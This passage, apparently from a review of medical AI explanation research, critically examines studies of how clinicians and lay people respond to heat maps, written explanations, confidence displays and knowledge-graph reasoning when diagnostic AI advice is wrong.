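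## How clinicians respond to explanations when the advice is wrong

If a system's advice is always right, any explanation that persuades clinicians to follow it will make them more accurate. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation, so its result cannot show whether the explanations were useful or merely persuasive.

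Few researchers measure the possible harm from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, found 33 studies that explicitly measured how explanations affect trust, and 24 of them reported a positive effect. Only six measured safety. Two of those reported a positive effect, two a negative effect, one a mixed result and one no effect. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. These features improved understanding and accuracy in 38 of the 53, but 22, including some of the same studies, found that some kinds of explanation increased mental effort or over-reliance.

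### Heat maps that revealed a biased model

In a 2023 randomised study in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. They decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The AI predictions came from either a standard model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians (226) also saw heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the prediction.

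The heat maps sometimes made the fault visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that researchers trained to predict a patient's age but presented to clinicians as a pneumonia model. Its heat maps highlighted collarbones and vertebrae, where bone density indicates age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

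Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI, a senior researcher on the study told CLP Magazine. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of support added to or subtracted from that figure.

| Predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by about two points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have undone more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse. Clinicians with a biased model and heat maps still did considerably worse than clinicians with no AI.

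This casts doubt on the idea that doctors will catch a model's errors if they can see its reasons. The heat maps highlighted the collarbones, but a clinician had to notice this, realise that collarbones are irrelevant to pneumonia, and conclude that the prediction was worthless. Some clinicians may have assumed that the model could detect something in the bones that they couldn't.

### Physicians who gave an open differential

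The clinicians in that study chose among three diseases, whereas Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians for an open-ended differential diagnosis. The paper is the preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

Each physician looked at 12 photographs of skin and typed in up to three diagnoses for each. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, cutaneous lymphoma or pityriasis rosea, a rash that usually clears up without treatment. Xu and colleagues mixed in other conditions and chose the images so that the AI was right about 79% of the time. Each physician saw one of four displays:

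- the AI's diagnosis and its confidence
- the same with a heat map
- the same with similar images that had the same diagnosis
- the same with a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

GPT-4V wrote a justification for whatever diagnosis a separate image classifier had predicted, so its text is the kind of after-the-fact explanation that Rudin objects to.

Working alone, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first for 11.5% of the images and in their top three for 16.1%. With the AI's help, these figures rose to about 33% and 60%. That is a large improvement, but even if all their correct first choices were for images the AI got right, they put its correct diagnosis first only about 42% of the time. They often seem to have listed it lower instead.

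Explanations did not clearly change physicians' accuracy. The AI's diagnosis and confidence alone raised first-choice accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 18 when a written explanation was added. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians in the study performed best when the AI gave no explanation, but the eight-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

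When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by about two points at most, whichever display they had. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to wrong advice. However, these physicians had very little accuracy to lose. Working alone at 11.5% accuracy, each would have correctly diagnosed only about 0.3 of the roughly 2.5 images the AI got wrong. If a patient has lymphoma and the AI suggests Lyme disease, a physician who switches from eczema to Lyme disease has followed bad advice, but her accuracy stays the same. To show that physicians resisted the AI's errors, researchers would have to count how often the physicians adopted its wrong diagnoses.

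Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, which is a fairer test of whether expertise protects people. They call someone "deferential" if that person answered correctly only on images the AI had got right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0).

The "deferential" label confuses deference with lack of skill. Someone who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance (0.885²) of getting both images wrong when the AI is wrong about two, and will then count as deferential if any other answer is correct. Students may therefore have seemed more deferential partly because they knew less dermatology. The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential people were the least accurate before they saw the AI's advice. Xu told MIT News that the people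 who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be led astray. That may be true, but this measure would produce the same pattern even if nobody deferred to the AI.

Written explanations did have one apparent benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations, and the benefit remained when the AI was wrong. This could matter even if a physician's first guess is no better, because a physician who knows she is unsure can order a test or refer the patient to a dermatologist.

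### The same displays with lay people

Xu and colleagues also tested the four displays on 623 people without medical training, who had to tell melanomas from moles. The AI gave correct advice on 10 of the 12 images each person saw. Its advice raised their average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but this average doesn't show how accurate they were when the AI was wrong. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the AI's advice.

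| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Written explanations look best overall only because the AI was usually right. Compared with showing only the diagnosis and confidence, they added 4.8 points when it was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If p is the AI's accuracy, they help on average only when

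p × 4.8 > (1 − p) × 6.5,

which requires the AI to be right more than about 58% of the time. The extra harm from written explanations is only just statistically significant (p = 0.035), so this threshold is rough.

In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V then described features of the mole as signs of melanoma, including a mismatch between its two halves. Xu and colleagues found that such explanations rarely included a feature that was absent, but often included one that was only partly present or hard to see. A lay person would be unlikely to recognise that the explanation had overstated the evidence.

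The quality of the text also seemed to matter little to lay people. When the AI was right but three dermatologists had rated its explanation poor, people who read written explanations still gained about 12 points more than those who saw heat maps.

The comparison between physicians and lay people cannot establish that expertise protected the physicians, because the two groups had different tasks. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department at Columbia, nevertheless describes expertise as a "firewall". Lay people started at about 70% accuracy on a question with two possible answers, so they had far more correct answers to lose. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may also have made GPT-4V's text sound confident. A more cautious explanation might do less harm.

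### Whether distrust leads clinicians to reject bad advice

Clinicians might reject bad advice if the reasons given for it look wrong. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* using AICare, which estimates a patient's risk from hospital records. It shows how the risk has changed over time, the test results that an attention mechanism scored as most important, and a summary written by a language model.

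The 16 participants were mostly doctors, with some nurses and trainees. They estimated either the risk that a dialysis patient would die within a year or the risk that a woman expecting more than one baby would give birth prematurely. Each assessed five real patients with AICare and five with an ordinary summary of the record.

In interviews afterwards, some clinicians described losing trust when AICare gave an illogical reason. One senior doctor distrusted it because it prioritized cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, in a way that contradicted conventional knowledge. Another described a summary that cited digestive disease as a risk although the patient's recorded value for it was zero. "When the conclusion contradicts clinical common sense, the doctor cannot trust it," she said. But a third doctor welcomed a surprising reason, saying that the system's emphasis on sodium and the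 hormone PTH "opened up my thinking".

A doctor should catch the digestive disease error, and could confirm it by checking the record. The cystatin C example is harder to judge because the model may have been wrong or may have found a real pattern. The importance score may also have misrepresented what the model used, as attention weights can. A doctor who overrules the system in such a case could be rejecting a correct prediction.

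Zhu and colleagues did not measure how much trust fell after clinicians saw illogical reasons, or report accuracy separately for the patients AICare got wrong. Overall, clinicians' confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale (p = 0.018). Chanda and colleagues found a similar rise in confidence and trust with melanoma explanations. Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy for only eight participants, whose correct answers rose from 25 to 29 out of 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

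Experience may have affected the results. The five senior participants went from 14 to 20 correct answers out of 25, while the three juniors went from 11 to 9 out of 15. Screen recordings showed that senior clinicians inspected individual points on the risk curve more often than juniors. Zhu and colleagues think the seniors were testing the system's logic while the juniors used it to structure their own analysis. Each comparison included only three juniors, so a larger study would need to test whether experience matters.

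Clinicians may still follow bad advice even when they trust it less. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. The recommendation was deliberately wrong in 11 cases. After each decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct.

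Participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They also rejected 16% of the correct ones. Researchers should therefore not treat a lower trust rating as evidence that someone has caught an error. The participants came from a paid online panel, and the researchers did not independently verify their credentials. Most were nurses, who do not usually make diagnoses, so the acceptance rate may be different for doctors.

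Displaying the AI's confidence could warn clinicians without giving a reason. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw the classifications of an AI that was 81% accurate. Later stages added probabilities, the location of the suspected tumour, and finally areas of high and low confidence within that location.

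When the system's confidence was below 90%, clinicians trusted it slightly less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide, as a confidence display should encourage them to do. Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high confidence led to over-reliance and lower accuracy, but this result probably comes from a mistake in the table. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points with high confidence (p = 0.020) and by 8.7 points with low confidence (p = 0.675). Those p-values imply standard errors of about 0.6 and 21 points, although the two estimates come from the same analysis and their standard errors are nearly equal on every other measure. If the p-values were swapped, both standard errors would be about 3.6 points. Accuracy would then have fallen significantly only with low confidence, probably because those images were harder.

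Explanations did not significantly change how mentally demanding the clinicians found the task. Their stress rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale when the display added the tumour's location (p = 0.015), but the increase was smaller and not significant in the final, most detailed stage. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so fatigue or practice could have affected these results.

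### Physicians using a knowledge graph

Direct evidence on graph explanations is much scarcer. The medical professionals who assessed DR.KNOWS rated written reasoning but did not use it to diagnose anyone. Clinicians have also evaluated graph paths from TxGNN (2024), but that system suggests drugs for a disease rather than diagnoses for a patient.

In *DIAGLINK*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a graph-based system with physicians making diagnoses. DiagLink uses GPT-4.1 to interview the patient by text, and combines it with PrimeKG to propose three diagnoses. The physician sees the likelihood of each diagnosis, a graph linking the diagnoses to the patient's symptoms, and written reasoning that she can edit. Clicking on a symptom shows its path to the disease in the graph.

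Volunteers played 12 patients from training scenarios for a British medical exam. Each of 12 physicians diagnosed three of these patients, one with each version of the system. In the version with separate tools, physicians interviewed the patient themselves by text and could consult the same graph and language model in separate windows. Another version differed from DiagLink only in hiding the AI's diagnoses until the physician confirmed that she wanted to see them.

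| Version | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in top three | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tools | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 18.6 minutes |
| DiagLink | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 7.8 minutes |
| DiagLink with diagnoses hidden at first | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 9.8 minutes |

The physicians were much faster with DiagLink, probably in large part because it had already interviewed the patient. The differences in accuracy amount to two or three patients. More importantly, every version included the graph, so the study cannot show whether the graph helped. Testing this would require a version with the same interview and proposed diagnoses but no graph.

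Zhou and colleagues also asked physicians how much they trusted each of DiagLink's 36 diagnoses. Trust averaged 81 out of 100 for the 17 correct diagnoses and 30 for the 19 wrong ones, a much clearer separation than Choudhury and colleagues found. This suggests that physicians could tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones, but they could have done much of this without looking at the graph, by following the likelihoods that DiagLink displayed. Those likelihoods averaged 67 for correct diagnoses and 36 for wrong ones.

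One physician using DiagLink did not include a correct diagnosis in the top three. The patient's lungs were scarred by nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic she had taken long-term to prevent urinary infections, but she could not remember its name. DiagLink proposed three other causes of lung scarring, and the physician submitted the same three.

Zhou and colleagues consider this outcome acceptable because DiagLink also recommended scanning the lungs and finding out which antibiotic the patient was taking, which would have led to the right diagnosis. But without a drug name to link to the patient's lungs, the graph could offer no path to the actual cause and could only support the diagnoses already on the list. The physician might have missed the cause without DiagLink too, but the case shows how a missing finding can leave both the system and its user with the same wrong list.

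### Seeing the AI's answer first

A physician who sees the AI's diagnosis before forming her own may stop looking for alternatives, which is called anchoring. Xu and colleagues tested this by having some participants make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, while the others saw the advice immediately. Once both groups had seen the same information, their accuracy was about the same. For physicians, the difference was two points (95% confidence interval −9 to 5).

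The order did seem to affect deference. Among physicians with written explanations, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. But with 153 physicians divided among four displays and two orders, each group had about 19 people, so the difference amounts to about four physicians. The measure of deference also has the problem described above. Xu and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they call them "clear evidence" that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

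Zhou and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from even less evidence. Because physicians did about as well with DiagLink whether or not it hid its diagnoses at first, they conclude that it causes no noticeable anchoring (p = 1.00). Their test, called McNemar's test, uses only the patients for whom one version led to a correct diagnosis and the other did not. Even if there had been five such patients and hiding the diagnoses had helped with all of them, the p-value would have been

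2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625,

which is still not significant. Anchoring would have had to change the result for at least half of the 12 patients before the test could detect it.

Asking physicians to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's is still a reasonable precaution. Hiding the AI's diagnoses added only two minutes per patient in DiagLink, and a recorded first diagnosis would let a hospital see how often physicians change a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's. But nobody has shown that this precaution reduces errors with these systems.

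### What carries over to concepts and graphs

The gap between trust and behaviour probably applies to any kind of explanation. Choudhury and colleagues found it without comparing explanations, and there is no obvious reason why showing clinicians a list of findings or a graph path would prevent it.

The results for written explanations are most relevant to systems that present a diagnosis in fluent medical language, including language models that turn retrieved graph paths into prose. A lay person who reads "irregular border" in such an explanation is in much the same position as one who reads it in a list of concepts. The experiments by Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts may help people catch errors when they can check each concept. GPT-4V's explanations often cited ambiguous features, which made such checks difficult.

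The biased X-ray model's implications for concept models are less clear. Clinicians might more easily recognise that a reason for diagnosing pneumonia is irrelevant if it is written as "low bone density" than if it is shown as a coloured patch over a collarbone. But a concept model can only display findings on its list. If the list contained only lung findings, information about age could leak into their scores. The display would then show "consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid) but not the bones, hiding a fault that the heat map had revealed.

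Graph explanations could hide the same fault, just as they can hide an entity-linking error. If an image model wrongly detects consolidation because the patient is old, the graph's path from consolidation to pneumonia will still be medically correct.

The size of these effects will not carry over to other settings, because it depends on how accurate the users and the AI are and on how many diagnoses are possible. Bad advice can do little to lower the accuracy of physicians who are right 11.5% of the time, but it could greatly lower the accuracy of a dermatologist using a concept model on familiar diseases.
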